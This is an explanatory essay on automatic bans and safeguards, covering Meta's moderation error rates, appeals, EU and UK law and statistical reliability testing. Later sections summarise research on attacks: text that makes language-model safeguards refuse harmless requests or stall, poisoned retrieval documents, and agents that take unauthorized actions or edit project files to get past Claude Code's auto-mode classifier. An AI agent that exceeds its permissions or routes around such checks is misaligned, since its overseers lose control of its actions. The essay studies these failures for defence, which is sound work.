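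MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* presents a lack of "meaningful assistance" for banned users as one of the Board's findings. In the decision, this complaint comes from the more than 750 public comments, which the Board summarized and called anecdotal. Because the case was a pilot, the Board offered guiding principles instead of formal recommendations. Meta welcomed the decision and promised an update, but by 30 October it had not told Radio New Zealand whether it would adopt the proposals, according to FutureFive.

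The Oversight Board had earlier asked Meta to have different human reviewers handle appeals. Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* quotes Meta's reply that extending this practice could create an "increased operational burden". The burden is real, but reviewing appeals takes far less work than reviewing every ban.

Sources differ on who now decides appeals at Meta. Constantin writes that Meta announced in March that it would give AI more power to handle them. The announcement (Meta, 2026) says that people will "continue to play a key role" in appeals over disabled accounts. Both can be true if software rejects most appeals and people decide the rest.

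### What Meta's figures show

Meta's main defense is that AI moderates better than people do. A spokesman told the New York Times that its newer moderation tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. He added that Meta's older tools had banned all five of the accounts the newspaper asked about.

If so, the new tools reduce both kinds of error. But the figures are relative, so we can't tell from them how many bans are wrong. Suppose human staff make 100 removals, 90 of them correct, and "mistakes" means wrong removals. The new tools would then make 99 correct removals and 8.7 wrong ones, so about one removal in 12 would still be wrong.

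Constantin also doesn't specify whether the figures cover whole accounts or single posts, or whether they give more weight to more harmful mistakes, such as those that destroy a business. Results probably vary by subject, too. In its March announcement, Meta reported that early systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these figures measure appeals. The new tools aren't to blame for those five cases, since older tools made the bans, but that doesn't help the people who were banned.

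Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives a precision for content removals of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, so roughly one removal in 11 or 12 was wrong. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision at over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram, and wrong removals at less than 0.1% of everything users posted. The 0.1% figure sounds more reassuring because it is a share of all posts, most of which were never at risk of removal.

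Meta measures the 91% on posts and other content, so it doesn't cover account bans. A ban can follow from one post, a series of strikes or suspicious log-ins, and the precision of bans could be higher or lower.

### Why successful appeals are a poor count of errors

An organization might try to fill this gap by counting successful appeals. Suppose it bans 100,000 accounts, 5% of the owners appeal, and 40% of those appeals succeed. If the reviewers judged every appeal correctly, 100,000 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 2,000 of the bans were wrong, leaving 3,000 appealed bans that were correct. But nobody has checked the bans on the 95,000 accounts whose owners did not appeal. Any number of those could be wrong, so the total number of wrong bans is between 2,000 and 97,000.

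Guessing from the appeals doesn't narrow the range. If owners who didn't appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, there would be 40,000 errors. Spammers may rarely appeal, which would make the true number much lower. But innocent owners also fail to appeal, because they never saw the notice, could not follow the instructions or expected another automatic rejection.

A worse appeal procedure can also lower the number of known errors. If the organization hides the appeal button and only 1% of owners find it, that number falls from 2,000 to 400, though the bans are no more accurate. A stricter reviewer has the same effect. A clearer notice may lead to more successful appeals and make the classifier look worse, even though more wrongly banned owners are getting help.

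### Auditing decisions that nobody appealed

The organization can estimate the missing number by reviewing a random sample of the unappealed bans again. Suppose auditors check 1,000 of the 95,000 and find that 30 were wrong. That 3% error rate suggests about 2,850 errors among the unappealed bans and 4,850 in all. The 95% confidence interval for the total runs from roughly 3,900 to 6,100, so the 1,000 extra reviews have narrowed the range from 95,000 to about 2,200.

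The sample has to be random. If auditors choose the cases that look doubtful, they will find more errors per case but can't estimate what share of all bans was wrong. They also need each account's data, so the organization must keep it until the audit. To limit automation bias, the organization can mix in accounts that the classifier cleared and hide the original verdicts from the auditors. It should restore every wrongly banned account they find.

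Auditors make mistakes, and these matter most when few bans are wrong. Suppose 1% of bans are wrong. If auditors recognize 90% of the wrong bans but also call 2% of the correct ones wrong, they will report an error rate of 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate. A second opinion on each apparent error would remove many of these false alarms.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), the company's staff audit removed content by labeling samples of it, including items nobody appealed, as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, and a third settles any disagreement.

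Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company uses the results to estimate the number of wrong removals. Meta measures precision separately for each type of violation, multiplies the error rate by the number of removals of that type, and adds up the totals. Suppose a company removes 300 million posts for spam, of which 5% are wrong, and 10 million for violence, of which 30% are wrong. Without separate measurements, applying the overall error rate of 5.8% to the violence category would give 580,000 wrong removals instead of 3 million. Error rates for account bans also need to be measured separately by violation type, since a false accusation of child exploitation does far more harm than one of spam.

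Audits also have to be frequent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) disclosed that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for a very brief period in late 2025. A small sample drawn once a quarter could easily miss such a short increase.

The Oversight Board wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable, under which rules, and how often a government requested the action. In the EU, Meta already reports account restrictions by reason. But the Board's list does not include an audited error rate, so a platform could publish everything on it and the public still couldn't tell how many accounts were wrongly disabled.

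### What the law requires

The best-known rule on automatic decisions is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organization must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Losing a social-media account is more likely to count as significant if the owner earns a living from it.

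In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a loan applicant a low score, and a lender had refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. If the court had agreed, neither company would have owed the applicant an explanation, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated. By the same reasoning, a vendor that scores accounts for a platform may be making the decision if the platform nearly always follows the score.

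Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires all but small online platforms to let users challenge a removal, suspension or ban free of charge for at least six months after the decision. Under Article 20(6), appropriately qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms may not make them solely by automated means. A platform may therefore ban an EU user automatically, but it may not use software alone to reject the user's complaint. In October 2025, the European Commission reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram were breaking the complaint rules by not letting users add explanations or evidence to their appeals.

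The EU AI Act regulates the design of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. It does not classify ordinary account moderation as high-risk.

- **Article 14** requires that people can understand such a system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. For remote biometric identification, two people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.
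- **Article 15** requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and makes providers state the accuracy in the instructions. It sets no number.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments that EU legislators agreed in 2026 postponed this to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The UK loosened its version of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D. Since these took effect in February 2026, organizations may automate most decisions that significantly affect people, though strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or religion. Organizations must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. UK law therefore relies more on what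 happens after a decision, so the quality of appeals matters more.

### The nominal human

One criticism of these rules is that an organization can satisfy their wording without catching any more errors. Suppose an employee receives 2,000 appeals a day, each with the software's recommendation already filled in. The employee would have about 14 seconds per case and, through fatigue, would soon approve the recommendations out of habit. Yet a qualified person would have taken part in every decision. Under the GDPR, the employee's involvement could also weaken the affected person's position, because Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated.

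Having an employee merely approve automated decisions does not by itself exempt them from the legal rules on automated decision-making. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, a token gesture is not enough, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The SCHUFA ruling considers how much influence the score has in practice. The UK Act treats a decision as solely automated unless there was "meaningful human involvement". People can also enforce a legal right, which Meta's users outside Europe often lack.

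This addresses the criticism about wording but not the one about errors. None of these laws specifies what share of wrong decisions reviewers must catch, and even a conscientious reviewer with too little evidence will miss many. Banning software from appeals wouldn't solve this, and the Oversight Board favors using AI to make reviews more accurate.

A regulator could test the reviewers by auditing a random sample of the appeals they rejected. In the example of 100,000 bans, the reviewers rejected 3,000 appeals. If auditors examined 300 of those and found that 60 came from innocent owners, about 600 of the 3,000 probably did. The reviewers would then have recognized 2,000 of the 2,600 innocent people who appealed, or 77%. If they had just followed the software, that share would be close to zero, even if they had signed every file.

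## Testing whether the target is met

The platform's managers will accept at most one wrong deletion per 10 million checks of innocent accounts. Before they let the system delete anything, they need evidence that it meets this target, and a test provides less evidence than people tend to expect.

### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier has a false-positive rate p, and engineers test it on n innocent accounts that are independent of one another and typical of those it will judge. The chance that it makes no mistakes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible, the engineers set this chance to 5% and take natural logarithms:

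n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so after n trials without an error, the 95% upper bound p on the error rate is about 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If the true rate were higher than this bound, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one error.

| Claim | Testing needed without a single error |
|---|---|
| At most 1 error in 1,000 decisions | 3,000 cases |
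| At most 1 in a million decisions | 3 million cases |
| At most 1 in 10 million decisions | 30 million cases |
| At most 1 in a billion per hour | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years on one unit |

A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to complete the last test.

If an error occurs, the engineers need more cases to support the same claim. The upper bound on the error rate is about 4.7/n with one error in n cases and 6.3/n with two. They should fix the size of the test beforehand. Suppose they plan 3 million cases for a target of one in a million, but extend the test to 4.7 million whenever exactly one error turns up. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly one in a million would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

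Good classifiers often fail such a test. One with half the allowed error rate would classify 3 million cases without a mistake only 22% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need an error rate of about 1/28 of the limit.

Testing a finished procedure for false positives takes less labor than the table suggests, because only accounts that the procedure would delete can be false positives. If it would delete 800 accounts a month, staff have to investigate 2,400 over three months, not 30 million. If staff recognize only half of the innocent owners, though, finding no false positives supports an upper bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. The accounts checked also have to be different. If the same owners return every month, three months of checks contain closer to 10 million separate cases than 30 million.

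Misses are harder to find. If the system misses 300 abusive accounts a month among almost 10 million others, a random sample of 10,000 would contain at least one of them less than a third of the time. The engineers would need another source of abusive accounts, such as complaints from victims, and those accounts may not be typical.

### Why testing can't show one failure in a billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli examined several ways to shorten such tests and concluded that none would work for software that controls something like an aircraft.

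Even testing many copies at once can take too long when the target is very strict. Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. At that failure rate, with 10,000 copies running, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear.

Another approach is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the fall in the failure rate. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers removed the first bug and on 0.08% after they removed the sixth. If that trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. At ten inputs a second, finding the last one would take hundreds of thousands of years.

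The third is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But testing can't establish that the failures are independent. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is hundreds of times more often than independence predicts. A century of testing would probably reveal no joint failures, and the engineers might conclude that the versions were independent. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independence predicted.

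The argument is weaker for software that receives inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system gets one input a day and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, engineers could demonstrate the same reliability in about 16 months. The platform's classifier is closer to this case than to a flight computer, since engineers can run it on years of stored accounts in much less time. The number of different accounts and the accuracy of their labels then limit what the tests can demonstrate.

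Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it with the test results. If the observer starts with no opinion and the software runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, a system has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, but only a 0.1% chance of running another million. An observer who expects a median time to failure of a million hours after such a short test must have believed in roughly that figure before the test began.

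Littlewood and Strigini also found diminishing returns from testing and repairing software. In data from a command and control system, the average time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less.

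### What other evidence can add

A strong prior belief needs its own justification, and the developer's record is one candidate. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer knows nothing else, the chance that the next system will also be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Even ten successes in ten attempts give only 92%. The formula assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no accepted measure of similarity.

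A mathematical proof can give stronger evidence, but only about a formal description of the system. Engineers could prove that the platform's software deletes only accounts scoring above 0.99, but they still would not know how many innocent shopkeepers score that high.

Testing each component separately takes far fewer accounts than testing the whole procedure, but only if the components make independent mistakes. Suppose the platform's detector is allowed to wrongly flag 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts, and a second check is allowed to wrongly confirm 1 in 10,000 of those. By the rule of three, the engineers could test the detector on 3,000 accounts and the second check on 30,000, instead of testing the whole procedure on 30 million. Without assuming independence, they would have to test the second check on 30,000 innocent accounts that the detector has already flagged. The detector flags about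 10,000 such accounts a month, so collecting them would take three months and require screening 30 million accounts.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, which looks back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, such as whether the program that marks the answers does so correctly. Requirements had also become stricter: the protection system of a proposed British nuclear reactor was allowed to fail on at most one demand in a billion, a limit a hundred times stricter than that for an earlier reactor, Sizewell B.

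If they rewrote their 1993 paper, they would put more emphasis on how confident anyone can be that a reliability claim is true. They also see advantages in considering the "probability of perfection", the chance that the software has no relevant faults. Careful development and proof are evidence that software has no such faults, but they provide little evidence about whether faulty software fails once in a thousand hours or once in a million.

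Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, developed a cautious way to combine prior evidence with test results. The assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, and the method calculates the most pessimistic prediction consistent with them. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a simple tank trip has no design faults, and the trip then passes n tests. In the worst case, the trip's chance of passing another n tests is about 97%, compared with 50% for an observer who started with no opinion. If the assessor was only 50% sure, the worst-case chance is about 83%.

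This helps with simple software but much less with a learned classifier. Nobody can reasonably be 90% sure that the platform's classifier never makes a mistake, because some innocent accounts have the same records as abusive ones. The engineers might instead be 90% sure that the error rate is within the target. But in the worst case consistent with that belief, the remaining 10% of the probability is on error rates so close above the target that no practical test could distinguish them from it. The engineers' confidence would then stay at 90% however many tests the classifier passed. Salako and Muhammad's model also treats failures as independent, and they cite earlier work in which small departures from independence changed the results significantly.

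Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect consider it infeasible to measure design faults with probabilities, and think that demanding such figures wastes resources and tempts people to deceive themselves. Others agree that nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and conclude that regulators are right to certify aircraft software by its development process alone. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is already making a claim about how often the resulting systems will fail. This is a good answer to both groups, but it doesn't provide evidence that a system meets its target. Littlewood and Strigini also reject a single numerical limit for all software, since a few lines of code in a reactor's protection system allow much better evidence than an air traffic control network.

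The platform's managers can therefore hope to test a target of 1 in 10 million directly, with several months of data and careful investigation. For a target of 1 in a billion, they would have to rely mainly on design, for example by making deletion reversible for a month.

### Nine misses in 52 cases

Small samples mislead even when the target is modest. Claude Code's auto mode let through 17% of the overeager actions in Anthropic's original test, but that is about 9 of only 52 cases. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit such a result:

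[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (9/52 = 0.173), n is 52, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The result is (0.210 ± 0.109)/1.074, so the test is consistent with auto mode missing anywhere from 9% to 30% of overeager actions. Narrowing the range to about 3 percentage points either side would take about 600 cases.

Anthropic measured the false positive rate much more precisely. Auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and the same formula gives a range of about 0.3% to 0.5%. This difference in precision is typical because harmless cases are plentiful, whereas each overeager case had to come from a real session in which Claude attempted something dangerous and somebody recorded it.

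Repeating a test on the same cases doesn't solve the problem, because averaging the results reduces the effect of randomness in the classifier's answers but adds no new situations. Anthropic may have averaged several runs when it reported that auto mode's fast filter alone missed 6.6% of 52 cases. A single run couldn't produce that figure, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%.

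In tests that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts to hijack its newest models in auto mode succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the 95% upper bound on the success rate would be 3/720, or 0.4%. But the testers used 72 scenarios and tried each one ten times. If attempts at the same scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 3/72, or 4%.

### One product, several error rates

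Even a large sample measures the error rate only for cases like those in the sample. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 with AmPermBench, a set of deliberately ambiguous tasks. Auto mode let through 81% of the unauthorized actions and blocked 20% of the permitted ones. If "allow" is treated as the verdict that triggers the action, the false-positive rate was 81% and the miss rate was 20%.

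The test's 128 prompts asked an agent to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The prompts varied in how clearly they stated the request, how many items they covered, and whether a mistake would affect a shared system. For example, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" when someone else has a job with almost the same name.

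Each of Anthropic's 52 cases depended on a person noticing the problem. Ji and colleagues instead labeled actions using a list of permitted targets, which they fixed in advance for each prompt from the ticket number, the owner and the system named in the request. They counted any action on another target as unauthorized, even if no user would have spotted it. A language model applied these rules to the agent's 253 actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions.

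| | Unauthorized actions allowed | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| **All 253 actions** | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| **160 actions the classifier examined** | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| **93 file edits that skipped the classifier** | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

More than a third of the actions never reached the classifier because auto mode exempts edits inside the project folder. In AmPermBench, some of the files in that folder controlled the jobs and the stored data. When the usual command was unavailable, the agent edited the file instead, with the same effect. Engineers who tested only the classifier would have missed these 51 failures.

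The classifier also did badly on the actions it examined. One likely reason is that it isn't given the output of the agent's commands, so it often can't check who owns a job. Ji and colleagues suggest that it instead reacts to how sweeping a command looks. It allowed 94% of unauthorized actions when the prompt named a single target and 78% when the prompt covered a wide range, although differences between the four kinds of task explain part of that gap.

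Other tests of auto mode gave still other rates.

| Test cases | Harmful or unauthorized actions allowed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside, reported in March 2026 | 5.7% |
| 52 real overeager actions, reported in March 2026 | 17% |
| 142 unauthorized actions in AmPermBench, April 2026 | 81% |
| 1,053 clearly dangerous commands, reported in August 2026 | 11% |

Anthropic improved the classifier between spring and August, so the last figure partly reflects a different product. The first three mostly reflect different cases. Ji and colleagues say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17% and warn against applying it to ordinary use. They tested one model on four invented kinds of task, with one run per prompt.

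To estimate its own risk, a company has to find out which cases its agents' unauthorized actions resemble. If 90% were like Anthropic's and 10% like AmPermBench's, auto mode would let through 0.9 × 17% + 0.1 × 81% = 23% of them. With an even split, it would let through 49%. The platform's engineers should likewise measure their detector separately on shopkeepers, new users and each country, because a good average can hide frequent errors on one group of owners.

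### Freezing the policy before the test

Engineers can also fool themselves by adjusting a system until it passes the test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that prevents this, called READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment). It tests the software and people together, under a policy that determines which cases a person reviews.

1. Define what counts as a success, and set the lowest acceptable success rate.
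2. Divide the cases into a development set and a held-out set.
3. Use the development set to choose the cheapest policy that seems to meet the target.
4. Freeze the policy, including its thresholds and its rules for human review.
5. Run the frozen policy on the held-out cases.
6. Calculate a lower confidence bound on its success rate, and accept the policy only if the bound meets the target.

If the policy fails, the engineers must test any revised version on new held-out cases. Without this rule, a team that tried 20 inadequate policies, each with an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, would have a 64% chance of accepting at least one.

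Using the lower bound makes the test much stricter. Suppose the target is 95% and the policy succeeds in 480 of 500 held-out cases. Its observed rate is 96%, but the 95% lower confidence bound is about 94%, so it fails. With 485 successes, the bound is just over 95% and the policy passes.

READY counts repeated runs of the same case as one case. When several cases come from the same patient or customer, the calculation has to treat them as a group. On the platform, 50 accounts run by one spam operation would be one such group.

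Chatrath and colleagues tried the procedure on 16 AI systems that answered questions about patients' medical records, with 750 cases in total. The act verdict was "accept", which meant that no clinician checked the answer. On their own, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8% of cases correctly and Sonnet 5 answered 72.5%. To qualify at a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of its cases to a person and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Accuracy alone was therefore a poor guide to how much work each system would save.

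The weakest part of the calculation is often the human reviewer. If the system accepts a share c of cases and is right in a share a of those, and reviewers are right in a share h of the rest, the overall success rate is:

ca + (1 − c)h

With c at 70%, a at 80% and h at 95%, the result is 84.5%. If h, the reviewers' accuracy, is only 75%, the result falls to 78.5%. Chatrath and colleagues allow an assumed value of h where nobody has measured it, but the approval then depends on that assumption. READY can also calculate the lowest h at which the policy would still pass, which managers can compare with their own staff's accuracy.

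A target of 76% is far too low for an irreversible action, and in a single success rate, a wrong deletion counts the same as a missed spammer. READY allows an additional limit on serious harm. The platform's managers should set a separate limit for each error and require the frozen policy to meet both. The policy should include the software that carries out deletions and lifts suspensions, because that was the part that failed at Discord.

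### Going live in steps

Held-out cases come from the past, so the managers still need to test the system on new ones. They can start with a trial where the system records its verdicts but doesn't act on them. Staff investigate every account it would have deleted, and a wrong verdict doesn't harm the owner.

A trial in which the classifier only observes can hide some consequences of its errors. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compares three candidates for a classifier that decides what permissions an AI agent needs for a task. RoBERTa-large was more precise than Claude Haiku, but it withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, compared with 11% for Haiku. In an observation-only trial, these mistakes have no effect and RoBERTa-large looks better. Once the classifier enforces its decisions, the agent has to ask a person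 for the missing permission or the task fails.

The managers can then let the system act on a small, random share of accounts, preferably by suspending them first. This tests the parts that the trial left idle, such as notices, appeals and the software that restores accounts. It is a weak test of the error rate, so the evidence for the target still has to come from the larger trial. If the share is 1%, the system makes about 100,000 live checks a month. By the rule of three, a month without a wrong action rules out only rates above 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 wrong actions a month at full scale.

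Anthropic introduced auto mode in a similar order. It first offered the feature as an option, then made it the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. It initially left the feature optional for enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change.

Once the system is fully live, the quickest warning sign is the number of actions it takes. Suppose it deletes an account only when two detectors agree, and this happens about 27 times a day. If the deletions are independent, chance alone would produce 45 or more in a day only about once in three years. The managers could have the system alert an engineer at 45 deletions and stop deleting at the daily cap of 60. A sudden drop should also trigger an alert, because a broken data feed may be causing the system to miss cases.

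The daily count can't reveal a slow rise in errors. If wrong deletions increased from one a month to ten, the average daily count would rise by only 0.3. Staff can notice that only if they keep investigating deletions, either all of them or a random sample.

The managers should also decide in advance how many confirmed mistakes will switch off automatic deletion. Suppose the limit is four in a month, staff find every mistake, and mistakes happen independently.

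| True average of wrong deletions a month | Chance of reaching the limit in a given month |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 3 | 35% |
| 10 | 99% |

A system that exactly meets its target would be switched off unnecessarily about once every four years, while one that is ten times worse would rarely run past the first month without being switched off. If staff find only half the mistakes, the limit has to be lower. They should look for mistakes while the platform still has the deleted data, so that they can restore the accounts.

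People hesitate to stop a system that seems to be working. HMRC, for example, went on opening thousands of child benefit enquiries after it realized something was wrong. If a limit is agreed in advance, the suspensions can stop without anyone first having to win an argument.

The managers also need a plan for after the switch-off. The platform can hold suspicious accounts' posts and send the accounts to moderators. A plant can't simply disable a tank's high-level trip, so it would have to stop filling the tank until technicians had repaired the trip.

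Repairing the software doesn't make the earlier evidence valid again. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a fix can introduce a new fault worse than the old one, and that engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired version for a long time without failures. The platform's engineers should therefore treat a repaired or retrained detector as a new one. They should test it on fresh held-out cases and run it with its automatic actions turned off before they let it delete accounts again.

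## Defending against people who trigger or evade the action

Even if the platform's engineers show that their system wrongly deletes at most 1 innocent account in 10 million, an attacker could still get almost any account deleted. An error rate is an average over the cases that arrive. If p(x) is the share of cases that look like x, and e(x) is 1 when the verdict on x is wrong and 0 when it is right, the error rate is the sum of p(x)e(x). A test on ordinary accounts uses the ordinary values of p(x). An attacker who finds one case with e(x) = 1 can submit it repeatedly, which brings the error rate on the attacker's cases close to 100%.

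Finding a case that the classifier misses may take little effort. If a classifier misses 1% of spam accounts and attempts succeed independently, a spammer needs 100 accounts on average to get one through, and can then copy that account. The platform can retrain the classifier, but the spammer will adapt again. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes this pattern in Doppelganger, a Russian influence campaign. After years of takedowns, its operators split one large operation into several smaller ones that use different tactics.

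Evading a safeguard is only one option. An attacker can also try to set it off against someone else.

| System | Act verdict | Attacker causes a wrong action | Attacker causes a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | "Abusive", so delete | A rival loses an account | A fraudulent account stays up |
| Security software | "Malicious", so delete the file | A company loses its database | Malware keeps running |
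| Gatekeeper for an AI agent | "Allow", so run | The agent runs a harmful command | The agent can't do its work |

Automatic action makes attacks on the platform and the security software much more damaging. On the platform, someone who can trigger a false alarm can destroy a rival's account without breaking into it.

### Security software that deleted its owners' data

Many security products detect malware by looking for signatures, which are short sequences of bytes found in known malicious files. Tomer Bar and Shmuel Cohen of the security company SafeBreach found that an outsider without a password could make two such products, Microsoft Defender and Kaspersky's software for Linux, misclassify a victim's own files as malware. The products classified a whole file based on a small fragment, even if an outsider had supplied that fragment.

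*EDR = Erase Data Remotely by Cooking Unforgettable (Byte) Signature Dish* (Bar and Cohen, 2023) reports that the software deleted web server logs and entire databases. Products from CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne, which use machine learning, did not react to this attack, though a different one might work on them. Bar and Cohen's 2024 talk, *EDR = Erase Data Remotely*, reports that the attack also deleted stored email and files that virtual machines need to start. Defender also deleted the log of its own detections. According to TechRadar's *Windows Defender could be tricked into deleting databases*, the two researchers were afraid to try the attack on Microsoft's Azure cloud because they might have irreversibly destroyed other people's databases.

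Microsoft needed several attempts to fix the problem. Its first patch, in April 2023, protected most databases but not web server logs. The second, in December 2023, exempted files in a particular database format. Bar and Cohen got around that patch too. They also found that the exemption, which was meant to prevent false positives, made Defender miss malware that imitated the exempt format.

Microsoft then improved its exclusions again and pointed out that customers can set Defender to quarantine files instead of acting on them automatically. Kaspersky did not consider the problem a security vulnerability, but said it was planning improvements. Quarantine is much better than deletion because staff can restore the data. But a website stops working as soon as its database is quarantined, so an attacker could still cause an outage.

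### Making a language model refuse its users

Language-model safeguards can have the same weakness. An "unsafe" verdict makes the system refuse the request. Refusals don't destroy anything, but a clinic that relies on the model loses the service for as long as the attack lasts.

*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) measured how often adding a short piece of text made safeguards refuse harmless requests. The table gives the attacker's best result in each setting.

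| Safeguard | What the attacker could do | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Study a full copy of the model | 99% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Only send requests and read the answers | 87% |
| GPT-3.5 | Only send requests and read the answers | 53% |
| GPT-4o | Only send requests and read the answers | 16% |

The attacker also had to get the text into the victim's requests, for example by tampering with the program that sends them. These models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Zhang and colleagues tried two defenses designed to stop people from tricking a model into giving harmful answers. Both made the new attack less effective, but they also ruined the safeguard, which then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and refused more than 10% of harmless ones even without an attack.

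An attacker may not need access to the victim's computer, because some assistants search a collection of documents before they answer, and the collection may include web pages that anyone can edit. In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) set off a model's safeguards by planting text in such collections. With one planted text per question, GPT-4 refused 79% of the targeted questions in one data set and about 25% in two others. It had answered all the targeted questions before the attack.

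### Stalling the safeguard

An attacker can also stop a safeguard from giving any verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied language models that check each action an AI agent proposes. An "allow" verdict lets the action go ahead. Hostile text in a web page or file made these checkers reason for much longer before answering. Across eight models, they produced 13 to 63 times as much text as usual, and one check took more than 12 minutes.

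The obvious remedy is a time limit, but designers must then decide what happens when it expires. The researchers tested two options by giving a shopping agent ten tasks with a 30-second limit.

| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, allow after 30 seconds | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, block after 30 seconds | 3 of 10 | 34 |

The system failed differently under each rule. When it allowed unchecked actions, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order without review. When it blocked them, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins under either rule. Ten tasks are too few to compare the completion rates closely.

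That conclusion is too pessimistic if the rule can differ between actions. When a check times out, a shopping agent could still scroll and search but not pay. The attacker could then still prevent a purchase but not cause one. Blocking is the better default for anything irreversible, if the agent can wait safely. The designers also need to keep one stalled check from delaying others. In another experiment, agents that shared a checker with a poisoned agent waited about two minutes.

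### False complaints

On social media, attackers may be able to trigger the action just by reporting their target. Meta tracks this threat as "mass reporting", which it defines as coordinated abuse of its reporting tools to get accounts or posts wrongly removed, usually to silence someone. In 2021 the company took down a network in Vietnam that had done this to activists and other critics of the government. According to *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021), the network's members filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of false complaints against their targets, mostly from real and duplicate accounts. Gleicher doesn't say how many targets lost their accounts, so the case is good evidence that people attempt mass reporting, but not of how often it works.

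A rule such as "suspend any account after 50 complaints" would make these attacks easy. Counting only complaints from older accounts would help less than it seems to. In 2026 Meta found about 575,000 mass-produced accounts in Pakistan, enough for 11,500 separate groups of 50 complainants. Most of the accounts were dormant, and Meta believes someone was probably storing them until they were old enough to look trustworthy.

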